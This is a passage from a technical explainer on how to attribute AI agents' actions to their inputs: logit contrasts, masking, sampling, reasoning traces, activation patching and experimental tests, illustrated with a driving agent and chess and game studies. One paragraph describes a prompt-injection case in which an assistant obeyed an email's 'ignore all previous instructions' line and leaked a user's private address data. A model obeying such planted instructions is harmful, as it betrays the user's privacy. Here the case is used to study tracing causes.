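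With k = 2, the driving agent drops Continue, so comparing Brake with the rest means comparing it with Swerve. The obstacle contributes nothing to that comparison, but it is the reason Swerve was shortlisted. Without it, Continue would have a logit of 3 and Swerve 2, so Continue would take second place. A full explanation therefore starts with the difference between the logits of Swerve and Continue, which shows why Swerve was shortlisted over Continue (the obstacle contributes 3 and the wet road −1). It then uses the log-odds among the remaining actions to explain which one the agent was likely to choose.

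Other agents have to follow rules that forbid some actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual technique, which replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, so that softmax gives the action a probability of practically zero. In the paper's example, four actions have equal logits, and the gradient of the first action's log-probability with respect to the logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Forbidding the third action changes the gradient to (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). Game-playing agents rely on this technique, and *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) applies it to scheduling jobs on machines.

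If the network and the scene stay the same but a rule forbids the driving agent to swerve, the probability of braking rises from 0.867 to 0.98. When Brake is compared with the other available actions, gradient times input rises from 0.36 to 3 for the obstacle and falls from 1.88 to 1 for the wet road. The obstacle becomes the main reason for braking because the only remaining alternative is to continue.

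The network's logit for a forbidden action is unreliable, because training sends no gradient to that logit in states where a rule forbids the action. Its value in those states depends on what the network learned elsewhere. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a strategy game, using a mask that blocked the selection of invalid units, then removed the mask. On a 10 by 10 map, the average score fell from 40 to 26, and the agents tried to select an invalid unit about 129 times per game of at most 200 steps.

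Subtracting the replacement value instead causes a subtler error. That value is a constant, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of Brake's logit minus Swerve's is just the gradient of Brake's logit, which again credits daylight with 3 points. Centring the logits over the full list causes a similar error and gives daylight 1 point. The analyst should leave forbidden actions out of the calculation. If a passenger asks why the car did not swerve, the answer is the rule that forbade it, which may depend on facts that the network never received.

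### Continuous actions

Some agents choose a quantity, such as how hard to brake. According to Rozada, Wai and Marques (2025), in *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, such agents typically sample from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose mean μ depends on the state, often with a constant standard deviation σ. Any exact value has a probability of zero, so one compares densities. The value of a density depends on the units of measurement, but the ratio of two densities does not. For an action a and a foil f,

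log(π(a | s) / π(f | s)) = (a − f) × (μ − (a + f)/2) / σ²

Suppose σ is 1 and a wet road raises the mean deceleration from 3 to 4 metres per second squared. The log-ratio for a deceleration of 4 against a foil of 2 then rises from 0 to 2, so the wet road contributes 2.

With a constant σ, each feature's contribution is its contribution to μ multiplied by (a − f)/σ². The foil then affects the scale and sign of the contributions but not which feature matters most, so attributing μ directly is simpler. The log-density of the chosen action alone is a poor target for gradients because its derivative with respect to μ, (a − μ)/σ², is zero when the agent takes its most likely action. If an action has several independent parts, such as steering and braking, their log-densities add, and so do the contributions.

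### When the action is a string

A language-model agent acts by writing text, for instance a command to a tool. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the log-probability of an action is a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Adding the same constant to all the logits at one step does not change that step's term, so it does not change the sum. A sum of raw logits would also include the component that the logits share at each step.

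When two strings begin with the same tokens, those tokens cancel in the comparison, and the first token that differs may account for most of the contrast. Tan and colleagues compare single tokens for this reason. They look for a better token among the model's ten most likely ones. If none is there, they look among those of a stronger model from the same family, and otherwise they pick one by hand.

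Tokens after the first can matter too. Suppose an agent writes "brake" with probability 0.6 and "swerve" with probability 0.3, and follows "swerve" with "left" or "right" equally often. "Brake" is then four times as likely as "swerve left", with a factor of 2 coming from the first token and another factor of 2 from the choice of direction. In free text, the first difference between two replies may reflect only wording. If one reply starts with "Brake" and another with "The car should swerve", comparing "Brake" with "The" reveals little about the choice, because "The car should brake" also starts with "The".

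Several strings can also mean the same action. Suppose the agent writes "brake" with probability 0.3, "stop" with 0.3 and "swerve" with 0.35. If it samples, it brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.35. If it is greedy and picks the most likely string, it swerves. An explanation of the sampling agent should therefore compare the total probabilities of the two actions, while an explanation of the greedy agent should compare individual strings. The gradient of the log of an action's total probability is the average of the gradients of its strings' log-probabilities, weighted by each string's share of the total. A phrase in the prompt that only moves probability from "brake" to "stop" therefore contributes nothing to the sampling agent's decision to brake.

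Open-ended text has too many possible strings to list, so an analyst has to sample replies and group them by meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, do this to predict what an agent would have done in another situation. In their example, an agent that meets a bear picks option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. A token-based method predicts that the agent would again favour option 2, while theirs predicts another cautious action.

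They also tested the method on 250 short biographies after altering a model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-based one. The comparison favours their method because it conditions on the profession, but the result still shows how much meaning a token-based method can lose. Their method also needs many extra samples and a list of categories that someone has to choose.

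### Reasoning before the action

Many language-model agents write out some reasoning before they act. The reasoning is output when the model writes it and input when the model goes on to write the action. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until one specifies five things:

- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
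- what stays fixed
- the output to explain
- the process that generates it
- the features that may receive credit

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but it is a mistake to conclude from the first that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

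To measure the effect, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and chat-formatting tokens the other 36%. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the previous one. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so the shares could be quite different for an agent that writes pages of reasoning.

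The choice of score mattered about as much. Rankings based on the logit, the log-probability and the probability correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.62, and the log-probability and the probability agreed least. Integrated gradients can differ between these two scores, as they do for the driving agent, but some of the disagreement may be numerical error, because the model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks and this selection changes abruptly along the integration path. With 50 steps, the sum of the attributions typically differed from the true change in the logit by 121% of that change, or by 37% when Nguyen kept the selection fixed. Recomputing the shortlist for truncated sampling along the path would cause similar abrupt changes.

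A small example shows what is at stake for an agent. Suppose that the driving agent writes an argument for braking or for swerving, and then acts. It argues for braking 90% of the time on a wet road and 50% of the time on a dry one. It brakes 99% of the time after arguing for braking and 5% of the time after arguing for swerving, whatever the road. On a wet road, it argues for braking and brakes. The contribution of the wet road depends on the score:

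| Score | Wet road's contribution |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of braking, with the argument fixed | 0 |
| Log-probability of the argument and the action together | 0.59 |
| Log-probability of braking, averaged over possible arguments | 0.54 |

The zero is correct because the road has no further effect once the argument is there. But someone who asks why the car braked probably wants the last row. The second row is close to the last here only because the two arguments are short and fixed. An instruction to reason in French would make an English argument almost impossible, which would change the second score enormously even if the car braked just as often.

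*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes an agent's action to user messages, memories, tool results and the agent's own reasoning. The method reveals the history one piece at a time and records how much each piece raises the log-probability of the action the agent took. In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email, and the assistant sent private address data to a stranger. The method traced this to the email, which contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. About 94% of the time across eight such cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked. But the gains depend on the order of the history, so if an agent restates a tool result in its reasoning, the tool result gets most of the credit because it came earlier.

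An investigator may also care about only part of an action, such as the amount of a refund. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the auditor states the question in words, for instance which policy justified an action or where one of its parameters came from.

### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a model's reasoning and answer together. The method keeps the response fixed and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It then replaces the chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text token, computes the sum again, and divides the difference between the two sums among the replaced tokens.

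A gradient describes only very small changes, so it generally gets the size of this difference wrong. DeltaTrace uses the values from both runs. Where one number in the network depends on another, it divides the change in the output by the change in the input to get the slope between the two runs. For a product, it multiplies the change in each factor by the other factor's average over the two runs. If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, their product rises by 13. DeltaTrace attributes 2 × 3.5 = 7 of this to a and 3 × 2 = 6 to b, whereas the gradient at the second point would predict a rise of 19. One backward pass combines these slopes, and the contributions add up exactly to the change in the score.

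The slopes of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits sum to zero over the vocabulary, so a shift common to all logits cancels. For the driving agent's log-probability of braking, the method attributes 0.36 to the obstacle, 0.60 to the wet road and 0 to daylight, which matches integrated gradients to two decimals.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning problems in 13 tasks, using the model Qwen3-8B. In a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how quickly the score falls, DeltaTrace did best on 10 tasks. It also found more of the relevant evidence than any other method in six tasks that hide facts in a long text. Its top 10% of tokens contained 14% to 78% of that evidence, depending on the task, compared with 8% to 53% for FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. On a second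 model, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace in the deletion test on 9 of 13 tasks.

The deletion test uses the same marker and score as DeltaTrace, which gives the method an advantage, but the results for evidence do not depend on this in the same way. None of the tasks involved an agent. The main drawback for explaining an action is that the target is a score for the whole response, which gives credit for the wording of the reasoning as well as for the decision. Liang and colleagues allow the score to cover only part of the response, so an investigator could hold the reasoning fixed and score only the action. Subtracting the results for an alternative action would then give a contrast between the two actions.

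### Choosing a target for a household robot

Few papers on agents discuss the choice of target openly. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023), in *MAEA*, are an exception. They studied simulated robots that follow instructions such as making a cup of coffee, and wanted to know how much each policy relies on the camera image, the instruction and its own previous action. They considered five targets:

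- *The training loss* shows what the robot should attend to in order to imitate the expert better, which mixes up how it chose with how it ought to choose.
- *The expert's action* shows what would have led the robot to act like the expert.
- *All the logits together* would suit the purpose, but some networks do not allow credit to pass back from every possible action.
- *The predicted mask*, which marks the object that the robot wants to handle, favours the image over the other inputs, and some policies have no such mask.
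- *The predicted action* is what the robot selected, and this is the target they chose.

The paper's reasoning fits a robot that takes its most likely action. The paper does not discuss the effect of adding the same constant to every logit, but its formula targets the highest softmax probability, which such a shift leaves unchanged. Gradients are tiny at steps where the robot is confident, so averages over many steps mostly reflect the steps where it was undecided, unless each step is rescaled first. The method also discards the signs of the contributions, so its percentages show how strongly an input affected the action but not whether it counted for or against it.

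The expert's action is more useful than this list suggests if it serves as the foil, because the difference between its logit and the logit of the robot's chosen action then addresses why the robot departed from the expert.

### Targets for each selection rule

| How the agent selects | Question | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Why was this action likely? | One-against-rest log-odds at the temperature in use |
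| Samples | Why was it likelier than one alternative? | Difference of the two logits, divided by the temperature |
| Samples | Would this draw have gone differently in another scene? | No attribution; rerun the sampler with the same random numbers |
| Takes the highest logit | Why this action and not a given alternative? | Difference of the two logits with a fixed foil, plus a check of which changes alter the action |
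| Samples from a shortlist | Why did an action make the shortlist? | Its logit minus that of an action just outside |
| Samples from a shortlist | Why was it likely to win? | Log-odds among the actions on the shortlist |
| Obeys a rule that forbids some actions | Why this permitted action? | Log-odds or logit differences among permitted actions only |
| Chooses a quantity | Why this amount and not another? | Log-ratio of the two densities |
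| Samples text | Why this action and not another? | Log-ratio of the combined probabilities of the strings for each action |
| Reasons, then acts | What mattered once the reasoning was there? | Log-ratio of the two actions with the reasoning fixed |
| Reasons, then acts | What in the prompt led to the action? | Log-ratio of the two actions, each averaged over freshly sampled reasoning |

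## Testing claims about why an agent acted

A suitable target ensures that an attribution concerns the choice, but doesn't determine what the attribution proves. An engineer who reports that the car braked because the road was wet could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What it needs besides a target that ignores common shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | The wet road made braking likelier than swerving | A stated foil and baseline |
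| Counterfactual | On a dry road, the car would not have braked | A rerun with a realistic change to the feature, under the agent's own selection rule |
| Mechanistic | A certain unit in the network produced the preference for braking | An intervention on that unit |
| Purposive | The car braked in order to avoid a skid | Behaviour in many situations where rival goals predict different actions |

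Attributing Brake's logit minus Swerve's directly supports the comparative claim. The other claims are about what happens when something changes, or what the agent is trying to achieve, and they can be false even when the comparative claim is true.

Whether a claim holds also depends on what the feature is supposed to have influenced. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes that follow, and of the agent's predictions. If the driving agent's logits are action values, daylight affects its prediction but not its behaviour. To explain behaviour, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the probability of selecting an action, which stays the same when the same amount is added to every logit. It trains a second network to estimate the Shapley values,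 and its guarantee of exact values covers only states the agent visits.

### Deleting features from the driving scene

The simplest way to test a counterfactual claim is to remove a feature and run the agent again. For the driving agent, the results are:

| Scene | Brake | Swerve | Continue | Fall in log-odds of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | |
| Without daylight | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0 |
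| Without the obstacle | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.19 |
| Without the wet road | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 1.92 |

The wet road matters most, then the obstacle, and daylight doesn't matter at all. This is the reverse of the ranking from the raw logit for Brake. The contrasts all give daylight zero, but the contrast with Swerve puts the wet road first and the contrast with Continue puts the obstacle first. They disagree because each compares Brake with only one alternative, while deleting a feature affects both alternatives. Integrated gradients of the one-against-rest log-odds give the correct order.

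None of these deletions makes another action better than braking. On a dry road, a greedy car's choice depends on how its software breaks the tie between braking and swerving, and a car that samples would still brake about half the time. So the comparative claim about the wet road is true, but the claim that the car would not have braked on a dry road is too strong.

The effects of deleting features separately also don't always sum to the effect of deleting them together. Removing the obstacle and the wet road separately lowers the log-odds by a total of 3.11, but removing both at once lowers the log-odds by only 2.57. The mismatch is worse when features are redundant. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and either one can raise Brake's logit by 4 when it detects an obstacle, but the logit rises no further if both do. When both detect an obstacle, deleting one sensor's signal changes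 nothing, which might suggest that neither matters, but deleting both lowers the logit by 4. Shapley values would assign 2 to each sensor.

### Which chess pieces matter to a move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example of the problem of shared contributions. In one position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but without it every white move is worth much less, so it has the same role as daylight in the driving scene. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues highlights White's queen because it scores a piece by how much the value of the chosen move falls when that piece is removed.

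The remedy that Puri and colleagues propose is called SARFA, for specific and relevant feature attribution. It removes a feature, which turns the state s into s′, and applies softmax to the action values in both states. It then combines two quantities:

Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp is the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action a when a feature is removed. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the softmax probabilities of the other actions after and before the removal. A feature scores highly if removing it lowers the probability of the chosen action without changing the relative probabilities of the others. Adding the same amount to every action value changes neither Δp nor D.

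For the driving agent, SARFA gives the wet road a score of 0.54, the obstacle 0.29 and daylight 0. The obstacle would score 0.34 if D were zero, but D is positive because removing the obstacle also makes continuing more likely than swerving. It is debatable whether the obstacle should score lower for this, since a feature can be a good reason for braking and also affect the order of the alternatives.

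To find out whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, with one of three kinds of map or none:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

The method by Greydanus and colleagues measures changes in the whole policy or in the value of the state, so it highlights pieces that affect any move. Both older methods did worse than no map, although the paper's text describes the one by Iyer and colleagues as slightly better than none. That method, which uses the raw action value, did worst. This fits the idea that shared contributions mislead people, but the three methods also differ in other ways.

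The study shows that SARFA's maps point to pieces that matter for solving the puzzle. It doesn't establish that they describe how Stockfish chose its move, because a good map of the puzzle could pass this test even if the engine had used something else. Stockfish also picks the move with the highest value instead of sampling from a softmax, so expressing the values in hundredths of a pawn rather than pawns would change SARFA's scores without changing Stockfish's moves.

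### Testing stories about Atari agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps (heat maps) to explain game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 made claims based on such maps, 46 in all. Forty of the claims sought to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

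Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own with agents trained on the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. Most saliency methods alter pixels, for instance by blurring a patch, which can produce screens that the game would never show. The team instead used versions of the games that let them change the game's state and then draw the screen normally.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular account holds that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the saliency maps highlighted the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this account by shifting the bricks sideways. If the highlight reflected a general concept of a tunnel, it should have moved with the tunnel, but its strength depended on where the tunnel was, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

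In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it occasionally, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the maps stayed almost the same. Changes in reward and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). The agent depended on the displayed score, but the maps gave little indication of how.

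The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency stayed within 0.063 of zero.

One of the three kinds of map in these tests was a gradient of the logits, so some of what it highlighted may have been common to all actions. This affects the Breakout result most, because that test compared maps only with other maps, and a map of raw logits could change because the shared component changed. The result refutes using the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but an agent could still aim at them. The Amidar result about the score is safer because that test also measured the points the agent earned. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. That would also be true of a map of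 the log-odds.

### Predicting or imitating the agent

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it predicts the action. Chen and colleagues tested this with ordinary attributions. They find the action that each feature supports most, take a vote among the features within a certain distance of the player, and count how often the winning action is the one the agent took. In a simplified Pac-Man with four possible moves, votes based on deleting one feature at a time matched the agent in 66% of states. SARFA reached 52%, and three gradient-based methods reached 28% to 30%, barely better than guessing. In three games played from images, the best methods reached 38% to 46%.

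Chen and colleagues got better results with outputs after softmax than before it. A shift common to all the logits is unlikely to be the reason, because their procedure compares a feature's attributions across actions. With a linear method, such a shift adds the same amount to each of these attributions, so the same action still has the highest one.

They also deleted all the objects at a given distance from Pac-Man, in 6,000 states. Deleting distant objects rarely changed the move. This contradicted several maps, whose high scores for distant food supported the counterfactual claim that the agent would have moved differently without it.

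*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) calculates Shapley values for an agent's decisions and also trains simple models to imitate the agent. If the policy gives probabilities, the method explains the probability of the action, which is a sound target. If the policy returns a single action, the method explains the action's number. With two actions numbered −1 and 1, a positive contribution favours the second. With more actions, the numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the actions would change the explanation even if the agent stayed the same. For example, a feature that switches the agent from action 1 to action 2 changes the output by 1, while one that switches it from action 1 to action 8 changes it by 7.

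Linear regression, one of the imitation models, had the same problem. It predicts the action's number and rounds it, and it scored almost nothing in RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions. Decision trees reached 99% and 103% of the original agents' scores there, excluding an agent that always took the same action. But these models are trained without the Shapley values, so the trees' high scores are not evidence that the values are right.

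Agreement with the agent can also be misleading. In a spacecraft-landing game, a decision tree chose the same action as one of the agents in 78% of states but earned only 46% of that agent's return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73% of states but earned 198% of the return. A few decisions evidently mattered far more than the rest, and averaging agreement over states hides their effect.

### Why a delivery network picks the next stop

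*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time, and reads each decision in three ways. A plain reading ranks the inputs by the size of their attributions. A contrastive reading attributes the logit of the chosen stop minus that of the best permitted alternative. A counterfactual reading looks for a small change, such as a later deadline or a larger vehicle, that would alter the decision.

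Afifi judges the explanations by five criteria:

- *Fidelity*: whether deleting the highest-ranked customers changes the decision.
- *Concentration*: whether a few inputs receive most of the attribution.
- *Stability*: whether networks trained from different random starting points give the same explanation.
- *Sanity*: whether the explanation works better for a trained network than for one with random weights.
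- *Actionability*: whether a small, permissible change leads to another decision.

Deleting the highest-ranked customer changed the next stop 46% to 52% of the time. In networks with random weights, the figure was 12% to 27%, so training accounts for much of the effect. Two networks of the same design ranked the same customer highest only about half the time.

Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were almost equally good at finding customers whose deletion changed the decision, but they attributed those customers' importance to different features. For one type of network, gradients assigned about 60% of the attribution to capacity and demand, whereas integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. Passing a deletion test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

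The contrastive reading is unaffected by shifts common to all the logits. The plain reading may be affected, because its description doesn't specify which output it attributes, and that output may be a raw logit. The deletion results still show which customers matter, since Afifi checks them against the decision itself. But the scores compare networks and attribution methods, not the plain and contrastive readings, so they don't show which reading yields better reasons.

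The counterfactual search divides the gap between the two logits by the gap's gradient to estimate how far an input must move to close the gap, then tries the three smallest changes by rerunning the decision. It found a change that worked in 32% to 49% of steps. In the driving scene, the gap between Brake and Swerve is 2 and its gradient with respect to the wet road is 2, so the road would have to become completely dry to produce even a tie. Because the search reruns the network, its successes are direct evidence for counterfactual claims.

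### Intervening inside the network

Testing a mechanistic claim requires changing an internal component. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, saves a component's activation from one run, and inserts it into the other. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the change in the output shows how much the component contributed to the difference between the outputs of the two original runs.

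Suppose the driving network has one internal unit for each feature. Copying the wet-road unit's value from a dry scene into the original scene reduces Brake's lead over Swerve from 2 to 0. Copying the daylight unit's value from a night scene leaves the lead at 2. If the researcher measured Brake's raw logit instead, the wet-road unit would have an effect of 1 and the daylight unit an effect of 3. Patching intervenes on the network, but the researcher still has to choose a suitable quantity to measure. This is one reason for the common advice to measure logit differences.

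Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used patching to test whether a network considers future moves. They studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which outputs a probability for every legal move without searching ahead and keeps separate activations for each square of the board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the best move. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log-odds of the original best move.

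The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square and two others with obvious roles, the most influential square in each position had an average effect of only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Together, these results support a mechanistic claim that a heat map of the board could not establish.

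A component can support a move that the network doesn't make. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network favoured the right move but the final output did not. Patching showed that the look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles too, with somewhat smaller effects. Later layers had overridden it. A claim that look-ahead produced a move therefore needs evidence that look-ahead supported the move and that this support decided the outcome.

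### The gap between attribution and patching

Direct attribution to components takes much less compute than patching, so researchers would like to use it as a substitute. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two methods in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model's output is a single number, a weighted sum of its final hidden state, so it can be divided exactly among the model's layers. Reward models have no softmax and no list of actions, so a shift common to all the logits can't explain any disagreement between attribution and patching.

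For a pair of answers, one better than the other, Nadaf attributed the reward to 64 components and then patched each with its activation from the worse answer. The rank correlation between attribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so attribution was a poor guide to which components had the largest patching effects. In one example, the last layer's feed-forward block had the largest attribution, 5.6, but almost no patching effect. The first layer's block had an unremarkable attribution and the largest patching effect, 30.3.

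Early components matter because later ones build on their output, and direct attribution ignores this indirect influence. Nadaf attributes the weak effect of late components to redundancy: other paths make up for what the patch removes. Redundancy can't fully explain the weak effect of the last block, because no later layer is left to compensate. Perhaps the last block makes a large contribution to the reward that is about the same for both answers, so swapping its activation changes little.

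The comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact correlations mean little. Whatever their values, a component's direct contribution and the effect of replacing it are different quantities, and only replacing the component tests a mechanistic claim.

Patching can miss a component's contribution because some networks contain backup components that become active only when another component fails. If a backup restores Brake's lead over Swerve whenever the wet-road unit is removed, the removal will appear to have no effect, even though the unit produced the lead in the original run. Testing components in groups can reveal this, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of components. Patching can also create combinations of activations that no real input would produce, and Nadaf's software includes a check that flags them.

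### Unrealistic inputs, baselines and interactions

Deletion tests assume that the agent's response to the altered input is informative. In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026), a companion study of routing and scheduling networks, only 19.3% of randomly altered inputs were valid problems. The others had customers with negative demand or delivery windows that closed before they opened. An agent's reaction to such an input reveals little about what it would do in practice. Chess has the same difficulty, so SARFA must not remove a king. SARFA also can't show that an empty square mattered, because it only removes pieces.

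Afifi kept only valid alterations that changed the decision, and checked whether attributions identified the kind of constraint most involved in the alteration. Gradient times input, applied to the log-probability, was right in 75% of cases on one routing problem and 35% on another. Weighting the attributions by how tightly each kind of constraint limits the best solution raised these figures to 97% and 77%. On a scheduling problem, both methods were right every time. The log-probability is a suitable target because it doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount, but attributions to it can still be wrong in most cases, as they were on the second routing problem before weighting.

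ReShap avoids unrealistic inputs by averaging over real situations that share the known features. However, this can credit a feature for what it reveals about other features. Suppose that there is always an obstacle, that half of all scenes are in daylight, and that the road is wet in 80% of daylight scenes and 20% of night scenes. Learning that it is day then raises the expected probability of braking from 0.68 to 0.79. On the wet road in daylight, daylight gets a Shapley value of about 0.06, even though the network never uses it to choose between actions. Setting features to a fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the baseline may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues used zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients and suspect that this contributed to the method's poor results in games.

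Interactions set a more general limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, one cannot conclude without strong extra assumptions that these attributions help a user predict the model's response to changed inputs better than random guessing. For example, suppose that the log-odds of braking rise as a road gets wetter, peak when it is half wet, and return to their starting value when it is fully wet. With a dry road as the baseline, completeness forces wetness to have a contribution of zero on a fully wet road, yet a slightly drier road would make braking much more likely. Attributions can still be useful for a nearly linear agent like the one in the driving example, but someone has to check that the agent is nearly linear.

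### Reasons and goals

Saying that the car braked in order to avoid a skid is a claim about its goal. No attribution to the outputs can establish such a claim by itself, because many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, as the example with a reward for being stationary showed. If two agents have different goals but the same policy, every attribution that depends only on the policy will be identical for both. A raw logit or action value may differ between them, but it may also differ between two agents with the same goal.

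Observing an agent in many states can narrow down the explanations for its actions. Suppose one hypothesis is that the car brakes to avoid skidding, and another is that it brakes whenever the road looks shiny. Both imply braking on wet asphalt, but they differ on dry, polished concrete and on dull black ice. If the car brakes on the ice but not on the concrete, the skidding hypothesis gains support. Atrey and colleagues recommend making such claims falsifiable by specifying which concept is salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour follows. One can then change the concept and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

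Changing how the environment responds to an agent's actions can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in the original environment. In the stationary-car example, one version of the reward included a penalty of 9 for braking but made being stationary more valuable. If the brakes stopped working but the penalty remained, an agent still learning from this reward would have a reason to stop pressing the pedal, whereas an agent learning from the original reward would not. An agent that no longer learns might keep pressing the pedal from habit, so this test suits agents that continue to learn or plan.

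Sandmann and colleagues found that in 68% of the overridden chess puzzles, most of which called for a sacrifice, the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. They measured which chess concepts each layer favoured and found that late layers leaned increasingly towards safe play. When they pushed the network's activations against this tendency, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. This evidence, though not conclusive, strongly supports the claim that a preference for safety affected the choice, because it combines a pattern over thousands of positions with an intervention that changes the action.

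The network's tendency towards safety was real, but it would be wrong to describe it as a means to winning. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles that estimate was higher after the right move than after the one the network chose.
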